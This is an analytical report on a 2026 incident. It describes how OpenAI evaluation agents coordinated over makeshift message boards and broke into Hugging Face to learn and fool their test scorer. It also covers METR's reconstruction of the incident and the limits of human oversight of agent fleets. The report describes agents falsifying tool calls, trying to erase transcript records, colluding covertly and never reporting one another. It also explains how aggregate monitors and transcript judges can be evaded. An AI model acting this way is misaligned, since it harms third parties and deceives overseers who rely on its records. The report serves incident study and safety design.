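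OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The statement says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the alert on 19 July, but it does not mention the sighting in May or the alert in June. It credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company. It adds that the details of what happened inside OpenAI may never come out.

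### Hindsight and the early signals

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", accepting that staff had enough reason to respond at the time, not only that an earlier response was possible. It also wrote in the post that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident.

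The evidence for "should have" is strongest for 27 June, when trained responders could see the message board. It is weaker for late May, because OpenAI has not said how much the team saw. It would help to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff dealt with in those weeks. Dismissing the 27 June alert was a serious error if it was one of three about agents leaving their test environment, but most people would probably have made the same choice if it was one of three hundred and the rest were harmless.

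OpenAI's report claims only that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response, whereas the headline of The Next Web's article says they could have prevented the breach. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, six days before the breach, and the agents were back on the internet less than three days later. The same repairs on 28 June might only have made the same events happen a week earlier. An earlier response would probably have prevented the attack only if the people responding had understood that the agents were working together, and had kept the evaluation closed or watched it closely after the restart.

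### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is expanding its plan for safety incidents to include a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Each of the procedure's four parts addresses something that went wrong between May and July.

First, a list of triggers will set out which behaviours staff must escalate and how severe each one is. These behaviours include attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to escalate the matter instead of settling it themselves.

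A second part covers employee reports as well as automatic alerts. This might have helped in May, when a team saw the activity but OpenAI has no account of a formal alert. It still depends on employees realising that what they have seen is worth reporting.

OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response. The company says recognising this kind of behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training. On 5 July, someone who worked on training might have recognised the messages as a habit the models had learned, while the security staff were focusing on the flaw in the server.

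Finally, the plan will make clear who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify other organisations and approve a restart. The provision on approving restarts would have applied to the decision on 7 July. OpenAI has also connected its monitors to a 24-hour paging system, and its 30-minute targets apply to that system.

Some of these changes were still only planned when OpenAI described them in August, and the company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. The changes address the failures of communication more directly than the failure of projection. A list of triggers can include only behaviour that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI says agents can behave in new ways that do not fit its usual incident categories. Involving more teams could also slow a response, unless the person on call can pause the agents first and consult specialists afterwards.

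The procedure does less to improve communication between companies. It covers notifying organisations that OpenAI knows its agents have affected, but on 16 July OpenAI did not know it had anyone to notify. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces showing what engineers asked of their agents and what the agents did. That would help investigators after an attack, but probably not during one. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. According to The Next Web, this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and the model that did most of the work in July was for internal research only.

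## What reconstruction after an incident can and cannot establish

Reconstruction means establishing, after an incident, what the agents did and why. Investigators may have weeks to do this and already know how the incident ended, while an operator has minutes to work out what her agents are doing. Suppose the operator on the evening shift stops the fourteen repair agents that were reading one another's reports, and her manager asks for an explanation the next morning. He is asking four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

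| Question | For the fourteen repair agents | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which reports did they exchange, and in what order? | Complete logs with reliable times |
| Why did the agents do it? | Did they want help with their faults, or something else? | Their written reasoning, compared with their actions |
| What caused the behaviour? | Would they have done it with easier faults or no shared folder? | Experiments on the same model, and records of its training |
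| What would have prevented it? | Would an earlier alert have led the operator to stop them? | Tests on people or safeguards that do not know the outcome |

The independent investigation of the July 2026 incident answered the first question fairly well and the second in part. It had little chance to answer the other two.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and one Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which METR estimates was worth about $400,000.

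By the end of the first visit, the only one OpenAI had planned, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To see how much the transcripts covered, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack from the agents' message board, looked among them for the transcripts of the agents that wrote the messages, and found three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

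For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every run that had used the main board during the incident, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The added transcripts changed the account considerably. The investigators learned from them for the first time that agents had falsified some of their tool calls. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a group project, was an agent's name, usually referring to the coordinator that sent about a tenth of the work assignments while it was active.

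The board needed reconstruction too. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million files and directories, and 1.2 million of them had names starting with the letters that agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to send it. After reassembly, the 1.2 million items came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators identified about 5,900 files, decoded roughly three-quarters of them and examined far fewer.

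### Checking for missing records

To test the larger set of transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search for the action that produced each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages. It traced another six to a particular agent but not to an action, mostly because part of the agent's transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message.

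METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95 percent of the messages, and a sample of 100 reasonably supports this. If agents outside the dataset had written 5 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 4 percent chance of including one or none of theirs. But the sample is too small to distinguish 97 percent from 99 percent.

The check also starts from messages on one board, so it doesn't cover agents that communicated elsewhere. Both OpenAI and the investigators found agents passing files through outside services, though searches of the transcripts suggested there was little of this. Agents that posted often are also more likely to be sampled than those that posted once. An agent that did something important and wrote a single message about it could easily be missing without affecting the check's result.

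Most transcripts were missing some of their agent's activity, partly because the containers (isolated environments) in which the agents ran sometimes reset, returning both the agent and its record to an earlier state. One agent later found messages it had written but could not remember sending. Allowing for such gaps, METR thinks it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

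### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly in time.

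If an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, the method places step 120 at 14:10. This is a good estimate if the steps took about equally long. But if step 110 was a 25-minute download, step 120 happened at about 14:27.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was nine hours out. However, known times tend to occur close together, so the test gives little information about long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were correct to within a few minutes.

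The reconstruction is accurate enough to show agents joining the attack over several hours, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. One analysis placed an act of tampering before the board existed, and the investigators concluded that the time, the order of the transcript or the analysis itself was probably wrong.

### Records the agents may have altered

In July a transcript could be false, whereas investigators usually assume that it is incomplete at worst. In the 7 percent of transcripts with misrepresented tool calls, at least 96 in all, the recorded command or result differed from the real one. The small tests that the investigators found were easy to recognise, and the transcripts also showed the preparations for them.

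A more worrying possibility is that an agent may have erased something without leaving a sign. METR found many attempts to edit earlier parts of a transcript, none of them successful, but it cannot rule out that one succeeded undetected. It argues that agents would have had to progress a long way from the small tests to a perfect erasure, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up. The argument is plausible because agents tended to announce their discoveries on the board. It is weaker for an agent that kept its method to itself, and the search that found the 96 transcripts missed others, including the transcript of the agent that founded the main board.

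The copy of the board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the machines that ran the server, so they could probably have deleted or changed messages before the copy was made. METR considers a significant change unlikely because agents had little reason to make one and every attempt it saw had failed. But it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

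Having both the message board and the agents' transcripts helped. If an agent deleted another's message from the board, the transcript of the agent that wrote it would still contain it, and a false entry in a transcript might contradict what the agent had told the others. But both records were on OpenAI's systems, some of which agents had broken into. A company that wants to rely on its logs after an incident should send copies, as the agents work, to storage that neither the agents nor their administrators' accounts can change. It can also compare its logs with those of outside services, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did with each other's evidence.

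### Thirty-three years of reading

Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days. If each contained a million tokens and a person reads 330 tokens a minute, which is about 250 words, one reader would need:

1,300 × 1,000,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 3.9 million minutes, or about 66,000 hours

Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 33 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The actual time is probably longer, because many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Three investigators reading ten hours a day throughout their visits would have finished three or four transcripts.

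The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI analysts, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. At the fastest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could in principle read the same 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. The analysts searched the full set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. They rated what they found, and the investigators read some of the most interesting passages themselves. But the analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators had to accept much of what they wrote on trust.

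Some of the analysis was wrong. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended heavily on how the investigators phrased a search. A strict search suggested that about 20 percent of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches suggested around 50 percent.

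The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved the change. A manager who read only such summaries could get a far too favourable picture of the agents.

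The most difficult possibility is that an analyst deliberately misled the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on it. METR saw no analyst lie, but is not confident it would have noticed. It would have been useful to repeat a few searches with another company's model, and to add some transcripts with known misbehaviour to see whether the analysts reported them.

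These weaknesses affect negative findings more than positive ones. A person can check an analyst's claim that an agent attacked Hugging Face by reading the transcript, but no single passage can confirm that no agent succeeded in erasing its records. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls altogether, which is a good reason to treat the negative findings with caution.

### Hugging Face's own investigation

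Hugging Face began its investigation knowing much less, because it did not have the agents' reasoning or know whose agents they were. It used AI analysts to examine a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. They put together a timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. According to Hugging Face, this took hours and would normally have taken days. The company did not publish its full technical timeline until 27 July, two weeks after the last action.

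Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models for analysis, but their providers' safety systems blocked the requests. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log did not leave the company.

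METR's investigators ran into similar filters on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI removed them for the investigation, a step METR calls crucial. Few victims of an attack can expect their supplier to do this at short notice. SANS advises companies to test an open-weight model in advance and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions is no substitute for having such a model. This advice seems right for anyone who runs a fleet, since incident transcripts are likely to contain attack commands and working passwords.

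Using an open-weight model still left a risk that the analysis would be biased. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know whether the attacking agents ran on a commercial model or an open-weight one, so it could not rule out that they ran on the same model it used for the analysis.

### Reasons and causes

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that the purpose of the "entire intrusion" was to steal the solutions to their test (Schneier quotes the company's summary). The transcripts suggest that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had already concluded that their task was impossible, so a solution may not have existed.

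To study motives, METR's analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
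| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and some agents may have wanted other agents' records to learn about the scorer. Hugging Face's inference was therefore partly right. Hugging Face could hardly have done better, because copying a dataset looks the same in a log whether an agent hopes to find the scorer or solutions or records.

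The agents' reasoning also makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and the investigators found none that had decided the attack was part of it. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join in. But agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, so investigators who look for a plan behind every step may infer one that the agents never had.

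An agent's stated reason does not explain why its model behaves that way. An agent may write that it wants to help its "peers", but this does not show where the inclination came from. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to work together in some settings, which could be part of the explanation. The impossible tasks, the long time limits, the shared server and the rewards during training may also have contributed. All of these were present at once, so the July records alone cannot show how much each one mattered.

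An experiment could separate them. The company with the evening shift could run a hundred copies of its repair agents with the shared folder and a hundred without it, then repeat both runs with easier faults. OpenAI has done some experiments of this kind on its own models. METR could not do them on the model behind about 95 percent of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company, but it makes the cause harder to find unless OpenAI later allows somebody to run the model under strict isolation.

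Financial regulators have had similar trouble with fast automated systems, even though exchanges record trading in detail. The futures price at the centre of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 fell for less than five minutes, but the two US regulators published their joint report almost five months later, on 30 September. They had to combine records from many exchanges and trading firms. They traced the fall to one very large automated sell order and the way other programs reacted to it. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through orders that he intended to cancel. The regulators had not identified those orders as a cause in their report.

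### Hindsight and prevention

Investigators who know how an incident ended find it hard to judge what somebody should have seen beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of little-known events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had happened. They rated that outcome as having been more likely than other people did, even when it had not happened. They also considered the facts that pointed towards it more relevant.

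People who had been told the outcome were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it was. Telling investigators to ignore what they know is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias.

The alert of 27 June, which OpenAI's on-call staff traced to an evaluation and allowed to continue, now looks like a clear warning. To judge their decision fairly, OpenAI could repeat part of Fischhoff's design by showing the alert, as it looked that day, to experienced responders who have never heard of the attack, mixed with other alerts from the same week. If eight out of ten stop the evaluation, the staff probably made a mistake that better training could prevent. If only one does, changing the rule about when to stop would help more than training the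 staff. Because the attack was so widely publicized, OpenAI might have to disguise the details or find people outside the industry.

Hindsight can also distort the choice of safeguards by making it seem obvious to close the server that investigators traced an attack to. Closing it would not necessarily have been enough, because the models had a general tendency to set up improvised message boards, according to several OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR.

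### What only reconstruction revealed

That tendency was found by comparing the July evaluations with earlier records, and nobody could have found it by watching those evaluations more closely. Willison, working from OpenAI's conference talk, dates the start of the story to 7 May, when OpenAI began a training run for an experimental model. An operator who saw a message board appear in July would reasonably have treated it as new. Reconstruction showed that the habit was two months old, and the rise in misbehaviour that OpenAI later found in its training records suggests that training had strengthened it.

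Designers of monitors can also learn from reconstruction what to look for. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then warned the rest to stop running an experiment, because the agents that had volunteered for it had all suddenly stopped posting. METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. Still, a live monitor could easily count the agents that stop unexpectedly, without having to understand their messages.

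The analysts also searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a person what the other agents were doing. They found between three and six, none of which told anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that there was nobody to tell, and none seems to have looked for a way to report. A company therefore should not count on its agents to report one another, but it could give them a simple way to do so, mention it in their instructions and test whether they use it. With such a channel, a fifteenth repair agent might have told the operator on the evening shift about the exchange of reports.

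Results like these justify much of the expense. They are most useful to people who run similar models and become less reliable as models change. A monitor that looks for agents exclaiming over a message board they had just found would have worked well in July, but a later model might join one without writing anything about it.

### Who should investigate

METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents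 across several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The proposed investigation has two parts. The first would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they might have done something worse. The second would look for the causes in training and assess whether the company's remedies address them. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests a shorter one could provide basic facts.

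| METR's proposal | What the investigators had in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and observe the effect | Outside the agreed scope |
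| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from start to publication |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI had investigated and responded well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state whether there were any important removals that they were not allowed to disclose, and they stated that there were none.

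That assurance is more useful for establishing what happened than for judging why. Most of the removed details, such as the exact number of agents launched, hardly affect the account of what happened. But OpenAI also removed some of the context about how it had trained and used the main model, which an outsider would need to judge the cause. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so readers have to rely on the investigators' paraphrases for the rest.

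Critics say that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent, because the company chose the period, controlled the data, could edit the result and will decide whether to invite the same people again. METR concedes part of this. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Some critics would prefer a system closer to US air crash investigations, in which a public body has legal powers to obtain evidence and publishes its own findings.

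Voluntary access did produce more evidence than OpenAI first offered. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead because it said a complete set would take much longer to assemble. In their next draft, the investigators pointed out that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI confirmed that the data covered only about 30 percent of it, invited the investigators back and gave them nearly everything for the period in question. The prospect of that figure being published may have helped, and the gap was easier for OpenAI to correct than a finding about its own decisions.

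Legal powers would help most with the questions that a company has the strongest reasons to leave out. They would not reduce the amount of reading, make the AI analysts more reliable or restore a record that an agent had erased. A public investigator would also need access to the models and enough computing power to use them, which in this case only OpenAI could provide.

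## Whether human situation-awareness models fit large, fast agent fleets

A short argument concludes that no operator can effectively oversee a large, fast fleet while it runs:

1. To oversee a fleet effectively, a person has to understand the situation in time to act.
2. Understanding a situation means perceiving its relevant elements, comprehending them and projecting what will happen next.
3. A large, fast fleet produces more relevant elements than a person can process in that time.
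4. So no person can oversee such a fleet effectively.

If this is right, no fleet operator can reach the state of mind that Endsley's model describes, and a company that relies on its operators to reach it is mistaken. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise has exceptions.

### Limits in place of understanding

Suppose that at 5:00 the billing manager bars agents from changing any bill less than 90 days old. When agent 371 tries to change this month's bills at 8:40, the database blocks it. Because the manager anticipated the problem, the operator doesn't have to understand it in time to stop the agent.

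*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for human oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that standard the manager's rule did well. But their definition also requires people to monitor the system and intervene, so the rule alone would not count as human oversight. They suggest that systems of many agents may need limits set before deployment as well as human monitoring.

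A rule covers only the cases somebody foresaw. The manager thought of recent bills, but not of a customer who is suing the company and whose old bills must stay where they are. If an agent starts to move those bills, only a person who understands the situation can stop it.

Limits also give people more time to understand. Richard and colleagues report that when people supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. A person still has to understand, in time, whatever the limits do not cover.

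### The charge that situation awareness explains nothing

The second premise relies on Endsley's model, which other researchers have criticised since the 1990s. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepts the term as a description of something worth studying but warns that treating it as a cause leads to circular reasoning. For example, an investigator might say that an operator let agent 371 carry on because she had lost situation awareness, then cite her letting it carry on as the evidence that she had lost it.

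The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They use "folk model" to mean an everyday idea that renames a problem without breaking it down into anything more basic. Such models are hard to prove wrong, so people apply them to almost any accident. *The danger of losing situation awareness* links this criticism to hindsight, calling loss of situation awareness a "post hoc judgment" that shows only that investigators now know more than the people involved did at the time.

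In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replies that many of her critics misread her three levels as a fixed sequence. In her model, people's goals and expectations direct what they look for, and what they do changes what they see next. They can also comprehend a situation without perceiving every part of it, because experience lets them fill gaps with what is normally true. Some critics still object that the model treats the environment mainly as a source of data.

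Researchers can best answer the charge of circularity by measuring awareness before anything goes wrong. If an experimenter freezes the display at 8:30 and the operator cannot correctly say which months agent 371 will move, her wrong answer is evidence that does not depend on what happens at 8:40. Poor awareness may still not be the cause of a later mistake, since tiredness could explain both the mistake and the wrong answer. To test this, researchers would have to change what the display shows and see whether answers and decisions improve together.

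No such measurement exists for most real incidents. Calling the decision of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June a failure of projection is reasonable, but it does not explain the decision, because nobody recorded what the staff expected to happen.

These criticisms damage the argument less than they seem to. Someone who rejects Endsley's model can still argue that the operator needs the right information in time to choose well, and that a large fleet produces too much information for that. Endsley's own reply is a bigger problem for the argument. If experienced people can fill gaps, the operator does not have to perceive every relevant element. She may know that repair agents normally run a test before they save their code, so she does not need to check all 250. But knowing what agents normally do is little help in judging one that has started to misbehave.

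### How much an operator needs to know

The third premise looks weaker because operators don't have to read everything an agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which a single coding agent writes six to nine times as fast as an adult reads. Developers still supervise single agents every day, because most of the words don't matter to their goals.

People already oversee much larger systems through aggregates, single measures that combine many parts. The staff of a national electricity control room watch the frequency of the grid, which should stay close to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When people use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. This one number summarises the balance among millions of devices, and the staff look more closely only when it moves.

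*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared awareness of a whole fleet with awareness of its parts. Six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that were inspecting five buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. The researchers interrupted each seven-minute mission three times for a SAGAT test, with one set of questions about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next, and another about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

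| What the questions covered | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission, comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission, projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mission, all three levels | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Drones, all three levels | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Pilots' knowledge of the mission fell only slightly as the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, while their knowledge of individual drones fell by more than a quarter. This is roughly what someone who favors monitoring fleets in aggregate would predict. Larger fleets also inspected more points in total, about 200 with 5 drones, 380 with 10 and 480 with 15, based on the per-drone figures. With 15 drones, the pilots largely stopped adjusting routes and dealt with problems as they came up.

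However, comprehension fell sharply, from 0.85 to 0.58, even though the mission average held steady. Perception may have risen partly because one question asked which buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones and five buildings the answer is more likely to be "all of them". Six pilots are too few to settle any of these points, and 15 drones are far fewer than 400 agents.

### Displays built around what must stay true

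Someone has to choose the aggregates, and ecological interface design offers a way to do it. The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this approach around 1990 for settings such as power plants. The designer works out which relationships must hold when the system works properly, then draws them so that a person can see when one breaks. In a plant, for example, the water entering a tank must equal the water leaving it plus any rise in the level. If the display shows a gap, water is escaping somewhere, so a person can detect even a leak that no one foresaw.

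The designer describes the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its equipment, so that the operator can start from a broken relationship and trace it to its source. For the fifty agents that move billing records, the main levels might be:

- **Purpose:** every old bill reaches the new database once, unchanged.
- **Balance:** the bills that have left the old database equal those that have arrived plus those in transit.
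- **Process:** agents copy each batch, check it and delete the original.
- **Equipment:** each batch has an agent, a machine and a storage location.

Suppose that by 8:30, 60,000 bills have left the old database, 59,200 have arrived and 500 are in transit. The other 300 are missing. No agent has reported an error, but the display shows the gap as two bars of unequal length, so the operator can notice it by comparing the bars instead of following each of the fifty agents. She moves down a level and finds that all 300 bills came from batches whose originals an agent deleted before checking the copies, and then sees that agent 388 handled all of those batches.

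The method is strong because, unlike a set of alarms, it doesn't require a list of possible failures. But it suits a power plant better than a fleet of agents. Water leaving a tank always changes the balance, but an agent can copy every bill to an outside server without changing it. Agent 371 wouldn't change it either, because all of this month's bills would arrive whether or not they had been wrongly overwritten. Most of what a company wants from its agents is a matter of policy, and a designer can display a policy only if someone has written it down and some system records whether agents follow it.

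Long and colleagues tested a simpler display of aggregates on people who supervise AI agents. Sixteen developers worked through six small coding tasks, once with their usual tools and once with ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a record of each agent's work and a dashboard of the whole group. With it, they completed 5.7 of the six tasks on average, compared with 4.2 without it, and ran about three agents at their busiest instead of two. They also rated the two arrangements on seven-point scales:

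| Rating out of 7 | Usual tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents finish or need help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent is working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The two largest gains are in awareness of the group. The gain for individual agents is smaller and no longer significant once the researchers adjust for the number of comparisons, and the changes in control and in redirecting agents are not significant at all. Participants plausibly explained that, with their usual tools, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they checked on it, which kept the details fresh in their minds. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation".

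A person can therefore know that an agent needs help without knowing how to help it. A dashboard for 400 agents would need to let people move quickly from the aggregate to the evidence behind it, as the missing bills led to agent 388. These are self-ratings, though, and three agents are too few to properly test whether aggregates can replace attention to individual agents.

### Where aggregates fail

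An aggregate measure can look normal while something is badly wrong, and some of these failures are more likely in a fleet of AI agents than in a power grid.

Identical models can fail together. Suppose each of the 400 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing in any hour. If they fail independently, about four fail each hour and hardly ever more than ten. If they fail only together, from a shared cause, none fail in 99 hours out of 100 and all 400 fail in the other hour. Both fleets average four failures an hour, so the operator can't tell from the average which kind of fleet they have.

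An operator would notice if 400 agents stopped, but is much less likely to notice if they all misread an instruction in the same way, because a display that highlights unusual agents would have none to highlight. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents share a memory, a change in it can shift the whole group at once, and observing agents one at a time will not reveal this. Having agents check one another also helps less than it seems to. Three checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors will together miss only one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same errors. The operator needs a comparison from outside the fleet, such as tasks with known answers or the same work done by a different company's model.

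Agents may also influence the records that people use to judge them. Many aggregates depend on a model that reads transcripts and scores them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judging model's rate of false positives by up to 90 percent. They also cite research in which rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the scores. If the fleet's "share of repairs completed properly" rises from 80 to 95 percent, the agents may be doing better work or writing better accounts of it. Counts made by the services that agents use, such as bills received by the database, are safer than scores based on what agents write.

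Covert cooperation is harder to see than the exchange of test reports on the evening shift. The operator noticed those fourteen agents because the number of reports they opened jumped. Suppose instead that they keep to the fleet's usual five an hour, and that nobody else happens to open a colleague's report that evening. The count would look entirely normal. But over eight hours they would open 40 reports, and the pattern of who reads whose would be different:

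- Among 250 agents there are 31,125 possible pairs. If 40 readings fell on pairs at random, the same pair would almost never come up twice.
- Among 14 agents there are only 91 pairs. On average, about nine of the 780 ways to match one reading with another would involve the same pair.

A display that counted repeated pairs would reveal the group, although agents working on related faults would also produce some repeats. It would miss agents that left messages where there is no access log, and agents that never communicate but behave alike because each can guess what a copy of itself would do.

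Aggregates are worst at revealing a single rare act. The fleet makes about 1.15 million tool calls in an eight-hour shift. If one of them deletes the company's only backup, no rate or average changes visibly. Showing the most extreme value instead of the average helps when the act is extreme on some scale, such as a bill for ten thousand times the usual amount. Deleting a file isn't extreme on any obvious scale, so the company needs a rule, set in advance, against deleting backups without approval. Such rules don't stop acts that nobody thought to forbid.

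The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. One person can probably monitor a large fleet for harms that break a visible balance, change a pattern or run into a limit, but nobody can monitor it for a rare, unforeseen harmful act that looks like ordinary work. A person supervising one agent could also miss such an act, but it has many more chances to happen in a large fleet.

### What recent accounts would keep and replace

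In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley keeps the three levels of her situation-awareness model but adds the AI system to what a person has to be aware of, including what it is doing and how far to trust it. She separates transparency, which helps people understand the system when they need to act, from explanation, which gradually teaches them how it works. In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she warns that a more capable system can leave people with less understanding of it.

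Her account suggests one advantage of a fleet of identical agents. An operator who learns that a model tends to report success without testing can apply this to all 400 agents that run on it, but would have to get to know 400 people one by one. The advantage lasts only until the company changes the model, or until agents with different memories stop behaving alike.

A more pessimistic view comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve what agents do gradually lose the skills and attention that oversight requires. They keep situation awareness as a goal but think that better displays cannot achieve it alone. Among other things, they would:

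- make the operator write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation
- let agents act freely within set bounds, so that they ask for approval only when a decision needs a person
- plant known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether she still catches them
- rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI

They also describe a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on what operators approve, and tired operators approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write confident, oversimplified plans. The approvals would then become another record that the agents influence.

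The planted errors seem especially useful for a fleet. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. If an operator approves 99 percent of requests, that rate alone doesn't show which has happened. If she also catches only 11 of 20 planted errors, when she used to catch 18, her attention has probably slipped.

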